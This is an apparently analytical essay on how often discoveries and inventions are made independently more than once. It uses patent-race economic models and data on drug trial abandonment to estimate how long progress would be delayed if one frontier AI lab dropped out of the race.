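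Freud's work on cocaine shows why it matters whether discoverers worked independently. In 1884 he was studying the drug's medical uses when he broke off to visit his fiancée. Before leaving, he suggested to an eye specialist, Leopold Königstein, that cocaine might numb the eye. By the time Freud returned, another friend, Carl Koller, had done the decisive experiments. Freud's departure seems to have caused little or no delay, which makes him look highly replaceable. But he had talked to Koller about cocaine too, so if Freud had never worked on it, local anesthesia might have taken longer to arrive.

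Shared inputs can have a similar effect in mathematics. Whitty describes three independent proofs of a theorem about Moufang loops, a type of algebraic structure, all from around 2003. All three relied on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman had published in 1987. Any one of the later authors was easy to replace, since two other proofs were available, but this doesn't show how long the field would have waited without Kleidman.

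Whitty also suggests that multiples become less likely when a result needs elaborate methods that few people can use. In 1998 Tom Fowler, a doctoral student, settled a 1977 conjecture about coloring networks with a long, computer-assisted proof, using methods that only a small, well-coordinated group had mastered. Whitty thinks it very unlikely that anyone else would have proved it that year, even though so many people were studying network coloring in the 1970s that anyone at the front of the field might have made the conjecture.

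### Lemley and the sole inventor

The legal scholar Mark Lemley uses the catalogues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) to argue that almost all significant inventions come from two or more teams at about the same time. If so, he reasons, it is hard to justify patents as a reward for inventions that nobody else would have made. He says inventors converge because they respond to the same consumer demand, build on the same earlier steps and work within the same laws of physics. He adds that a sudden change in supply can prompt many of them to start at once, as when better batteries make new portable devices possible.

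These are good reasons to expect some simultaneous invention, but the lists can't show how rare singletons are, because they leave singletons out. Lemley calls singletons "extraordinarily rare" and reads Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases as showing that inventors rarely have an idea that others don't develop in similar form. He also cites evidence that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. Lawsuits also tend to miss singletons, because a patent on something nobody else came up with is unlikely to lead to one.

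Lemley's case histories provide better evidence, although the meaning of "about the same time" varies. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day. He also cites a history that names eight inventors of the steamboat, including Robert Fulton, whose patent came decades after others' claims.

In a published critique of Lemley's article, John Howells and Ron Katznelson questioned his account of the historical record and whether the inventors he groups together had made the same invention. Lemley's own account of the light bulb raises the second question. He says that Thomas Edison didn't invent it, but found a bamboo fiber that worked better as the filament in a lamp by William Sawyer and Albon Man. If "the light bulb" means any electric lamp with a glowing filament, one already existed when Edison began, so he was replaceable. If it means a lamp that people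 would want in their homes, whether he was replaceable depends on how long someone else would have taken to find a filament as good as his, which can't be inferred from the existence of Sawyer and Man's lamp.

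## How often ideas are found a second time

Some researchers have taken a complete set of papers, patents or inventions and counted how many had a second finder. Their results range from about one patent application in 5,000 to more than half of major inventions. Much of the difference comes from what they counted and how much time they allowed for a second finder.

### Scientific papers

In spring 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. According to Clancy, who reviews most of the research on this question, 63% said yes. Only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project, but that figure is more useful for estimating a rate. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average and the risk stays constant, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%.

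The 63% and the 2.5% are compatible because a small risk on each project adds up over many projects. A scientist who completes 40 projects, each with a 2.5% risk of losing to a rival, has a 64% chance of losing at least once. The survey's main weakness is that the scientists decided for themselves what counted as the same result.

Structural biology has better records. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The upload stays secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, could therefore find teams that had worked out the same protein's structure without seeing each other's results. They called a project scooped if a rival's structure was released after the team had uploaded its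 own but before the team's was released. Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, about 5% were in such a race, and a project's chance of being scooped was 2.9%.

That chance applies to all projects, including many that followed up on proteins already solved. To judge replaceability, we need to know how often the *first* team had a runner-up. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) kept only one structure from each group of similar proteins, which removes most of the follow-up work. About 7% of these structures were in a race.

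Both figures leave out many rivals. A team that had collected its data but not yet uploaded a structure doesn't count as scooped. Hill and Stein found 1,778 such teams among projects with usable dates, compared with 979 that had already uploaded. Including them would nearly triple the number of runners-up, and would still leave out teams that gave up before uploading.

The measured gap between two teams also depends on which milestone we use. A team at Leiden University collected its data on one protein complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure a week before the Leiden team did, and Irvine's structure came out two months before Leiden's.

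Structural biologists expect much more competition than the archive shows. In a survey, 822 of them guessed, on average, that a promising finished project had a 27% chance of being beaten to publication. For comparable projects in the archive, the chance was about 8%. Merton treated scientists' fear of being beaten as a sign that others were close behind, but these scientists overestimated the risk about threefold. Some of the difference may come from rivals whose work overlapped in ways that the archive doesn't record.

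Painter and colleagues looked for duplicates in the text of papers by studying technical words that entered the literature on evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. Of 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is more plausible. Two people can also borrow the same word from another field without having the same idea.

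Michaël Bikard used citations instead. When two papers report the same finding, later papers tend to cite them side by side in the same brackets. Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, or less than one pair for every 2,500 papers. The pairs seem genuine, since many have similar text and appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. But the method can only detect a pair if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full text. If only one paper in a hundred could have met these conditions, there would be about four pairs for every 100 eligible papers.

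Two automated searches from 2025 cover many papers but don't give the rate of rediscovery. Among 12,564 highly cited papers, Li and colleagues classed papers as multiples if they had displaced the same earlier paper, whether or not they appeared at about the same time.

The search in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* produced 18,417 pairs of physics papers from the same year. Of the 80 papers checked, 34 (43%) were independent discoveries. Because the search had selected those papers for their resemblance to each other, this percentage measures how well the search works and is only weak evidence of how often physicists make the same discovery.

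### Patents

Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied earlier. When two parties claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a case called an interference to decide who had been first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides that number by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period and gets a rate of 0.02%. He counts every decision as a simultaneous invention, which is generous because the office ruled in a few of them that the claims didn't overlap.

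The true rate could still be much higher, because an interference happens only if the second inventor finishes, applies for a patent and claims substantially the same thing.

Clancy also estimates how often somebody later reinvents a patented invention. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Over the following decade, examiners cited about 14% of them when rejecting a later application for lack of novelty. Many such rejections only force the applicant to narrow a claim, so Clancy uses a sample from Frakes and Wasserman to estimate how many were fatal. In that sample, 56% of applications met a novelty objection and 32% never became patents. At most 57% of the objections (32 out of 56) were fatal, and that assumes lack of novelty caused every failure. Multiplying 14% by 57% gives 8% a decade, or about 0.8% a year.

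Clancy calls this an upper estimate but gives it little weight. It may be too high because some of the later applicants had read the earlier patent and were trying to adapt it, or too low because others searched the records, found the patent and gave up.

In 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months, instead of keeping them secret until it granted a patent. Lück and colleagues found that applications overlapping with pending ones then fell by 5 to 15%. Some inventors had evidently been repeating work they couldn't have known about, but secrecy explains only a small part of the overlap.

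### Major inventions

Most patents cover minor inventions, but Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Construction Physics, June 2025) looks only at important ones. It uses about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. For 105 of them (55%), Potter found that somebody else had described a workable version, made a serious attempt to build one, or built one. In 72 cases (38%), somebody else had succeeded or come close.

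The larger number includes some weak substitutes. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it found that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built his device, and he almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of the time. His patent is good evidence that other people could have the idea, but it wouldn't have given anyone a working transistor if Bell Labs had never existed.

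The count of 72 is more relevant to replaceability, though it has no time limit. A team in Berlin invented the electron microscope in 1931, and Reinhold Rüdenberg independently invented it in 1932. Inventors proposed or developed electrical telegraphs in 1804, about 1809 and 1816, but Samuel Morse only started work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing about them. Both inventions had several inventors, but the gaps between them ranged from one year for the microscope to 28 years for the telegraph.

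Potter tried to exclude copies. He left out Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanizing rubber, for example, because Hancock seems to have started after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. In less clear cases, he generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent. He found similar rates across decades and types of invention, which makes it less likely that a few unusual fields produced the result.

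### Why the rates differ so much

A longer time limit gives a second finder more chances to appear, and the measured rates rise roughly in line with the time allowed.

| What researchers counted | Time allowed for the second effort | Share with a second effort |
|---|---|---|
| US patent interferences | About the same time | 0.02% |
| Protein structures (chance that a project is scooped) | A few months | 2.9% |
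| New terms in evolutionary medicine | The same calendar year | 5.6% |
| US patents behind later rejections | About a decade | 8% |
| Major inventions, successes or near-successes | No limit | 38% |
| Major inventions, any parallel effort | No limit | 55% |

Time limits alone can produce large differences in how often ideas are found a second time. A constant 3% chance of rediscovery every four months adds up to about 60% over ten years. So the discoverers behind the protein figure and Potter's could in principle be equally replaceable.

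Important problems also attract more people. Hill and Stein tested this by predicting how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only facts known before the work began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Fewer than 6% of the structures with the lowest predicted citations were in a race, versus more than 10% of those with the highest. The number of teams varies even more. Clancy notes that the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

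The same pattern appears elsewhere. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have lost a race, even after he allowed for how much they had published. Patent examiners also cite valuable patents more often when rejecting later applications. These studies support Potter's suspicion that his rate is higher than Clancy's partly because his inventions are more important. But the highest-ranked proteins were in races only about twice as often as the lowest-ranked ones, so importance would have to matter far more for inventions than for proteins to explain the whole difference between the two rates.

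### From rates to waiting times

To estimate a delay, we need to know when a second finder would have arrived. If other people together have a constant chance *h* of finding the idea each year, then

*chance that nobody else has found it after T years = (1 − h)^T*

and the average wait is 1/*h* years. This is the memoryless race, with everyone except the missing discoverer still running.

Clancy applies this to a researcher who drops an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes first is 2 to 3% over a one-year project, the chance that nobody else will publish the idea within 20 years is 54 to 67%. If the project takes two years, the same risk is spread over twice the time, and the chance rises to 74 to 82%.

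| Chance that somebody else finds the idea each year | Average wait | Still not found after 5 years | Still not found after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 125 years | 96% | 85% |
| 2% | 50 years | 90% | 67% |
| 3% | 33 years | 86% | 54% |
| 10% | 10 years | 59% | 12% |
| 50% | 2 years | 3% | Almost none |

The protein data suggest shorter waits than Clancy's calculation does. He treats the risk as covering a whole project, but Hill and Stein's 2.9% covers only the months between a team's upload and its release. If that period lasts four months, the risk is about 8.5% a year, and about 17% of structures would remain unsolved for 20 years. That share would be 3% if the period were two months and 31% if it were six.

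Both calculations assume that every idea has the same chance of being found a second time, so the average rate is too high for most ideas and much too low for those that people compete over. Suppose one idea in ten has a 25% chance each year of attracting a second finder and the rest have no chance. The average is 2.5% a year. If every idea had that chance, 60% would still have no second finder after 20 years, but in this example 90% would have none. The other tenth would get a second finder after only four years on average.

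The chance may also rise over time as people fill in the surrounding knowledge and the missing idea becomes easier to see, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects.

Even in a field where many ideas are found independently more than once, losing a discoverer can delay an idea for a long time. Clancy suggests that the chance of someone else finding the idea in an important paper might be 10% a year, though this figure is illustrative, not measured. At that rate, someone else finds 88% of ideas within 20 years, which would look like strong support for Merton. Yet the average wait is 10 years, and after five years nobody else has found most of the ideas.

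So a high share of multiples can't support Amodei's claim that others would build the same systems "nearly as fast". For rivals to take six months on average, they would need about a one-in-six chance of building the system each month, or an 89% chance over a year. No population in these studies has an average rate close to that. The claim needs evidence that rivals are already close to finishing, as the runners-up in the protein races were.

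### Communities cut off from each other

War and political division have sometimes kept two groups of scientists from reading each other's work, so a discovery by one group didn't stop the other's search.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger measured the effect on research by comparing the titles of papers. Clancy explains that before 1914, an American paper's closest matches from Germany and its allies were about as similar to it as its closest matches from the United States. The similarity to enemy papers then fell steadily until the war ended. Afterwards the two sides' subjects stopped diverging, but they did not fully converge again.

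If existing knowledge led every scientist to the same next step, the two groups should have kept working on similar things. But titles show what people studied rather than what they discovered, and governments at war may have steered scientists towards different problems. The separation also lasted only four years, which is too short to tell whether finding an idea a second time would take ten years or fifty.

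The Cold War lasted much longer. At a rediscovery rate of 2 to 3% a year, and with no contact, most Soviet results from the 1970s and 1980s should still have been unknown to Americans in 1990. Some evidence fits this. Borjas and Doran, who studied how the Soviet collapse affected American mathematicians, describe how Andrei Kolmogorov established a school in Moscow that attracted outstanding students such as Vladimir Arnold. The United States had no equivalent, and its mathematicians did much less work in the school's subfields than expected for the size of the profession. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

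American mathematicians also began citing Soviet papers much more often once contact resumed, which suggests that they had been missing useful work. But the total number of mathematics papers and the citations they received changed little. Clancy's two explanations are that the most important results may have crossed the border despite the restrictions, or that people on both sides may have found them independently. The founding result that Cook and Levin share is an example of the second, since Cook found it in Toronto and Levin in Moscow.

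Clancy proposes a better test, which is to take the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and count how many had a Western equivalent. This would start from a defined set of important ideas, and the dates of the Western versions would show how long each had taken.

### Choosing a reference class for AI

Clancy expects a good deal of redundancy in work on important problems that people can see in advance. A capability that several labs have announced as a goal is one of these problems, and it has several teams working on it from the start. The average paper or patent is a poor comparison because most papers and patents never had a second team working on the same idea.

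The closest match among these studies is the one of proteins that at least two teams were already working on. When the losing team had already uploaded its structure, it followed the winner by an average of 0.36 years (about four months). This gap is short partly because the archive releases every upload within a year. When the losing team had its data but no finished structure, it followed by an average of 2.1 years. The average across both groups is about a year and a half.

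Those two years probably overstate how long the losers needed to solve the structure, because Hill and Stein found that beaten teams tended to broaden their projects, adding more proteins and more analysis of what the proteins do. But the winner's newly published structure may have helped them finish sooner, since many used a technique that builds on a similar known structure. The average also leaves out every team that gave up.

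Protein research and frontier AI also differ in cost. Hill and Stein put the cost of replicating a typical protein structure at $120,000, which many universities can afford. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier AI model. A protein team that drops out may therefore have unknown rivals ready to replace it, whereas an AI lab has few possible replacements, and most of them are known.

An unfashionable idea is no more likely to be found a second time than the idea in an average paper, and may be less likely. Clancy argues that progress is most fragile when nobody could tell beforehand that an idea would be important, because few people will have tried it. If the only team working on such an idea stops, it could take decades for another team to find it. Lemley writes that the rare inventions made only once often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. We have no reason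 to expect a competitor's planned research to produce the same accident.

Potter is less worried, because his list includes discoveries whose importance people recognized only later, such as electrical induction, and the rate of multiples is still high. He admits this is weak evidence, because he didn't separate those discoveries from the ones people had been trying to make. His list also can't include an important idea that everyone missed.

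The same capability can depend on ideas of both kinds. If only one lab takes seriously the method that turns out to work, an analyst who looks only at the announced goal will underestimate the delay from losing that lab.

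## Patent-race models and how rivals respond to an exit

Most of the delay calculations so far assume that when a lab leaves, its rivals carry on as before. But the rivals might spend more, because each is now more likely to win, or less, because they have less need to hurry. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s using models of *patent races*, in which several firms compete for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first.

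### One prize and two ways of paying for it

The standard model is a memoryless race in which a firm that spends *x* on research has a hazard rate *h(x)*, with diminishing returns. The winner receives a prize worth *V*, and the losers receive nothing. Each firm also considers its rivals' combined hazard rate, *a*, and the rate at which it discounts future money, *r*.

Loury assumes that firms pay for all their research at the start. A firm's expected profit is then

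*V·h(x) / (r + a + h(x)) − x*

If *r* is close to zero, the firm's chance of winning is its share of the total hazard rate. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) points out that the race is then equivalent to a Tullock contest, which economists also use to model lobbying and political conflict.

In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption. Their firms pay *x* per unit of time until somebody wins, so the expected profit is

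*(V·h(x) − x) / (r + a + h(x))*

minus any fixed cost of entering. A rival's success now ends a firm's spending as well as its hopes of the prize.

This one change reverses the response to an exit, so the remaining firms in Loury's model spend more. Their costs don't depend on how long the race lasts, and extra research raises a firm's chance of winning more when it has fewer rivals. If one of four equal firms raises its hazard rate by a tenth, its chance of winning rises by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points if there are three equal firms.

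A dominant firm is an exception. If its own hazard rate is higher than *a* + *r*, it spends less when a small rival leaves, because it was already likely to win.

In Lee and Wilde's model, the remaining firms spend less after a rival leaves because the race lasts longer, and a firm that raises its monthly spending has to pay the higher amount for more months. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains the same result with a formula in which a firm raises its hazard rate until the cost of raising it further equals the prize minus the value of still being in the race. A rival's exit makes being in the race more valuable, so the firm gains less by winning at once. Castañeda (1993), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Survey of Patent Races*, attributes the opposite results entirely to how the firms pay.

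### When four firms become three

To see how much this matters, suppose that discounting is negligible and that *h(x)* = √*x*, so doubling the hazard rate requires four times the spending. Each firm can then be treated as choosing its hazard rate *h* directly, at a cost of *h*².

In Loury's model, a firm maximizes *V·h*/(*a* + *h*) − *h*², which means choosing *h* so that

*V·a / (a + h)² = 2h*

With *n* identical firms, *a* = (*n* − 1)*h*, and the total hazard rate is √(*V*(*n* − 1)/2). The average wait is 1 divided by that rate, so going from four firms to three multiplies the wait by √(3/2), or about 1.22.

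In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm chooses a hazard rate *h* to maximize (*V·h* − *h*²)/(*a* + *h*), where *V* is the value of the prize, *h*² is the firm's research cost per unit of time, and *a* is its rivals' combined hazard rate. With *n* identical firms, each chooses *h* = *V*(*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1), so the total hazard rate is *V·n*(*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1). Going from four firms to three lowers the total from 12*V*/7 to 6*V*/5, which makes the expected wait 10/7, or about 1.43, times as long.

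If one of four firms left and the others kept their effort fixed, a project that would have taken 24 months would take 33% longer, a delay of 8 months. The delay is 5.4 months in Loury's model and 10.3 months in Lee and Wilde's.

| Number of firms | Longer wait, Loury | Longer wait, fixed effort | Longer wait, Lee and Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 9 | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| From 4 to 3 | 22% | 33% | 43% |
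| From 3 to 2 | 41% | 50% | 80% |

The remaining firms never make up the whole loss in these examples. In Loury's model, each of the three survivors spends 19% more, but its hazard rate rises by only 9% because of diminishing returns. In Lee and Wilde's model, each survivor's hazard rate falls by 7%, which adds to the loss.

The exact percentages depend on the square root. If research has sharper diminishing returns, firms have less reason to change their effort, and the increase in the wait moves towards 33% in both models. With a cube root instead, the wait is 26% longer in Loury's model and 39% longer in Lee and Wilde's.

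Neither model gives a sensible answer when an exit leaves only one firm. If that firm doesn't discount the future, it has no reason to hurry, because nobody else can take the prize, so the calculated delay is infinite. A firm with a positive discount rate would still want the prize sooner.

Loury's 22% also comes from comparing a race that began with four firms to one that began with three. If a firm leaves partway through and its rivals can't add to what they spent at the start, their hazard rates stay the same and the expected remaining wait is 33% longer. Lee and Wilde's figure applies whenever the firm leaves, because the firms in their model can change their spending during the race.

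Real research has both up-front and ongoing costs. Vickers considers a firm that pays for its laboratories at the start and for its researchers until somebody wins, and finds that an extra competitor could raise or lower its spending on both. An AI lab also has both kinds of cost, since it can cut its spending on salaries and electricity more easily than it can recover the cost of a data center.

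Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, argues that it is more realistic to assume firms pay for research as they go, because a beaten firm can stop spending. In that model, firms can vary their effort over time, and each works harder when it has more rivals, as Lee and Wilde also found. The two results are less independent than they appear. Vickers noticed that Reinganum discounts research costs but not the prize. When he discounted both and moved the deadline far into the future, the model became a special case of Lee and Wilde's.

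### A newcomer fills the gap

These calculations also assume that no new firms join. With free entry, firms keep joining the race as long as they expect to cover their entry costs. An exit makes the race more attractive, so a newcomer may take the missing firm's place.

Suppose the prize in Lee and Wilde's race is worth $70 billion. With the square-root rule, each firm expects to make $10 billion before its entry cost if four firms compete, and $7.8 billion if five do. If entering costs $9 billion, four firms can enter profitably but five cannot. When one of the four leaves, a newcomer can expect to make $10 billion, which is more than the entry cost, so it enters and the total hazard rate returns to its old level.

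Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2014), in *Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry*, prove a general version of this result. If potential newcomers are all alike and their profit depends on other firms only through total effort, free entry brings total effort back to the same level. This holds even if the firm that leaves is stronger than any newcomer, because several newcomers can replace it. Erkal (2007), in *Cooperative R&D under Uncertainty with Free Entry*, finds that the total rate of innovation also stays the same when firms form a research cartel, a group that coordinates its research, as long as some outsiders are still in the race. So if outsiders can easily enter, labs may be unable to slow AI by agreeing among themselves.

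But newcomers need time to prepare. In the 24-month race with fixed effort, an equally good newcomer cuts the expected delay from 8 months to 2.5 if it is ready after one year, or to 4.2 if it needs two.

The result also fails if newcomers differ, as Anderson and colleagues show. The next company in line may have worse researchers or pay more for its chips, so it would enter only against weaker competition. Entry costs can also rise. If the four firms in the example entered when it cost $9 billion and it now costs $12 billion, they may all stay, but nobody will replace one that leaves. This could easily happen in AI, where the existing labs started when training a leading model was much cheaper.

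### Followers who give up

No firm is ever ahead in the memoryless models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies races in which a firm's past work affects its chance of winning.

In their simplest model, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research, and all active firms work at the same pace. The prize is large enough to pay for one firm's research but not for two. A firm that starts even slightly late drops out immediately, although its chance of winning might have been almost as good as the leader's. It can never catch up in experience, so it knows the leader will be first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever the other firm does.

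The laggard has already left this race, so removing it changes nothing. Removing the leader can cause a very long delay, because its replacement has no experience and all the time the leader spent on research is therefore lost.

Fudenberg and colleagues then let firms choose their pace. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step towards the invention or take two, but two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Firms can see where their rivals were at the end of the last period, but not what they are doing now. If two firms are level and the finish is not too far off, both take two steps at a time. A firm that is two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader slows to one step at a time.

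Two tied firms that each have ten steps left will finish in five periods. If one of them exits, the other slows down and takes ten. Removing either firm therefore doubles the remaining time, even though the gap between leader and runner-up was zero.

If one firm is two steps ahead, the other has given up, so removing the laggard has no effect. Removing the leader delays the invention even if the laggard resumes at once. In that case, the delay is one period for each step of the leader's original lead, plus one for each step it has taken since.

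A laggard only one step behind affects the leader's pace. It sometimes sprints to catch up, so the leader sometimes sprints too. Without the laggard, the leader would always take the cheaper single steps.

Luck can also keep a trailing firm in the race. In another version of the model, firms first need a preliminary breakthrough, and a less experienced firm may make it first. If the leader exits before anyone has made the breakthrough, a rival may still be working on it. If the leader exits after the breakthrough, the other firms may have already given up, and replacing the leader would take longer.

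In the stepwise model, the sooner firms learn about their rivals' progress, the smaller the lead needed to drive a rival out. AI labs don't see each other's unreleased models, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can observe a lab's internal capabilities only after a delay. Labs may therefore keep competing when they would give up if they knew how far behind they were, which would make the leader easier to replace.

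### Followers who make the leader hurry

Vickers, sometimes with Christopher Harris, modeled races in which the trailing firm keeps competing and both firms adjust their effort. In one model, two firms must each complete several stages of research. A firm's effort determines its chance of finishing its current stage at any moment, so either firm could get ahead by luck.

Firms work hardest when they are level and close to the end of the race. A firm with one stage left works almost four times as hard when its rival also has one stage left as when its rival has three. If the rival has two stages left, the leader wins about 80% of the time.

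Vickers's effort rates imply that the race lasts much longer when one firm is further behind. Suppose two firms with one stage left each would take an average of 3 months to produce a winner. If one of them had two stages left, the average wait would be about 8 months. If it had three left, the wait would be about 19 months, even though the leader still had only one stage to complete. Most of the extra time comes from both firms working less hard when they are further apart.

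So weakening a laggard can delay the invention considerably, even if the laggard rarely wins. Removing it should slow the leader further, but the firms in Vickers's model don't discount the future, so we can't use it to calculate by how much. Removing the leader would cause a longer delay, because the remaining firm has more stages left and also faces no rival.

Harris and Vickers also studied an established firm that races only to stop a challenger from winning and might not want to use the new technology at all. If the challenger leaves, the established firm has no reason to continue, and nobody makes the invention. An AI lab that races mainly to keep a less careful competitor from developing a capability first has a similar motive. It might slow down a lot if that competitor left, though a lab that also wants the revenue would probably keep going.

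### Followers who work harder than the leader

Doraszelski reaches almost the opposite conclusion about laggards. In his model, accumulated knowledge can lead to success later without much further effort, so a firm that knows little has to work harder than one that knows a lot. He calls this the *pure knowledge effect*.

When the hazard rate rises in proportion to knowledge, the laggard always spends more than the leader, and the gap between them shrinks. In one example, the laggard wins 28% of the time even though it starts with no knowledge and the leader starts with one and a half times the level both firms would eventually reach. Removing the laggard would therefore cause a delay in many races, whereas it would cause no delay in the simplest model of Fudenberg and colleagues.

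The result is weaker when each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last. A laggard with little knowledge may then spend less than the leader until it has learned enough to make catching up worthwhile. With these increasing returns, the laggard spends more than the leader throughout the race in only 13% of the versions of the model that Doraszelski solved.

Removing the leader also removes its accumulated knowledge, but the laggard may have been catching up. Whether the laggard then speeds up probably depends on how much it knows. In Doraszelski's model, a firm with a lot of knowledge usually spends more when its rival is stronger, and a firm with little knowledge spends less. This suggests that an advanced laggard would spend less if the leader left, and a beginner would spend more. The evidence is indirect, because Doraszelski varied how much the rival knew but never removed the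 rival.

Doraszelski cites several studies of real firms trying to catch up, including makers of disk drives and high-end computers. He also describes the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster. If Celera's arrival caused the change, its early departure might have let the project slow down again. But the project had already announced the new date and might have kept to it anyway.

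### How well AI fits these models

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models AI competition by giving each company a continuing flow of profit, which rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rivals' technology improves. AI has no single prize that the first lab can patent, and a lab that reaches a capability second can still sell it.

This makes a lagging lab less likely to give up. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, followers quit because only one firm can win and the prize can't cover the costs of two. If second place pays well enough, a lab several months behind has good reason to continue. If the leader then stops, that lab can replace it, and the delay is closer to the gap between them.

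Lee and Wilde's reason for firms to slow down after a rival leaves also becomes weaker. Firms in their model stop spending on R&D when a rival wins, but an AI lab usually keeps developing its own version. If a lab's revenue and costs didn't depend on its rivals at all, it would choose the same effort whether or not one of them left, and the delay from losing one of four labs would return to 33%.

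If the losers can copy the winner, an exit may even make the remaining firms work harder. Doraszelski finds that when the loser earns as much as the winner, the race becomes a waiting game in which each firm does too little research because it benefits from the other's success. A firm that loses its rival can no longer wait for somebody else to do the work.

Reinganum gives an example in which imitation is free and the firms split the market. Each firm's reward is 16% of a monopolist's when there are four firms and 25% when there are three, so an exit gives every remaining firm more reason to do research. Reinganum concludes that when imitators can share the reward, extra competition might speed up or delay an invention. An exit could therefore make a capability arrive sooner. Copying a frontier model is neither free nor immediate, so AI is probably between this case and the winner-takes-all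 race.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI labs as competing for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe, and finds that more labs can make each one race harder. This resembles Lee and Wilde's result and suggests that the remaining labs would ease off after an exit. Their response still depends on how much a lab gains by being first, which increases as more customers switch to whichever model is currently best.

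AI progress also consists of many steps, each of which affects the race for the next. Vickers models two firms that compete for a series of improvements. If they also compete fiercely for customers, for example by undercutting each other's prices, the leader wins every improvement and gets further ahead. If competition for customers is gentler and each improvement is modest, the trailing firm wins the next one, so the two firms repeatedly switch places.

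In an industry where the same firm stays ahead, removing it would cause a growing delay because no rival is close. In an industry where the lead alternates, the laggard was going to make the next improvement anyway, so the leader's exit might not delay that step. It could still delay the step after that, which the former leader would have made, and an estimate based on a single capability would miss that delay.

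None of these patent-race models limits how much research the whole field can buy, whereas AI labs compete for a limited supply of chips and experienced researchers. If one lab closes, the others may be able to take over its share. Suppose the three remaining labs divide the fourth's budget equally, so that total spending stays the same. Under the square-root rule, the wait lengthens by only 15%, or 3.7 months on a 24-month project. That is less than in any of the four-to-three calculations above, but it applies only if the departing lab gives up its chips and staff, not if it pauses and keeps them.

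## What happened when competitors left real research races

The patent-race models make different predictions about whether a lab's rivals would speed up, slow down or give up after it left. Drug development offers a way to test them, because pharmaceutical companies often drop out of races. They have to register human trials of new drugs and generally announce when they abandon one, so researchers can see who was competing, when one competitor stopped and what the others did next.

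### When a rival's drug fails

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 drug projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014, counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as one project. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients, and only about 16% of the projects that reach it win US approval.

Krieger tested whether a company became more likely to abandon its project in the six months after a competitor abandoned one. The study compared these companies' projects with others of the same age, for the same disease, whose developers had not recently had news of a competitor quitting. The result depended on what the two competing projects had in common.

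| What the abandoned project shared with the remaining one | Change in the rate at which companies abandoned the remaining one |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same biological mechanism | Up 109% |
| Same mechanism, different disease | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No detectable change |

When a competitor's drug fails, a company has more patients to sell to, but if its own drug works in the same way, that drug may well fail too. When both applied, the risk of failure mattered more than the extra patients. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing that failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

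Most companies carried on even after news like this. They abandoned an average of 1.2% of phase II projects per quarter, so doubling that rate raises the chance of quitting within six months from about 2.4% to about 5%. Companies also drop many projects without announcing it. When Krieger counted those too, the base rate rose to 4% a quarter and the results were similar, which implies that the six-month chance of quitting rises from about 8% to about 16%. With three rivals left, the news would cause one more exit in roughly every 4 to 13 races.

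Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time without either company reacting to the other. Krieger checked this by looking only at projects too early in phase II to have their own results, and found a response of about the same size. A harder problem is that outsiders rarely know why a company gave up. *Competition and Attrition in Drug Development*, a University of Virginia dissertation, notes that firms withdraw drugs after bad trial results or when competition makes the drugs unprofitable. If the exits Krieger counted include some of these commercial decisions, the response to bad trial results is probably stronger than the average suggests.

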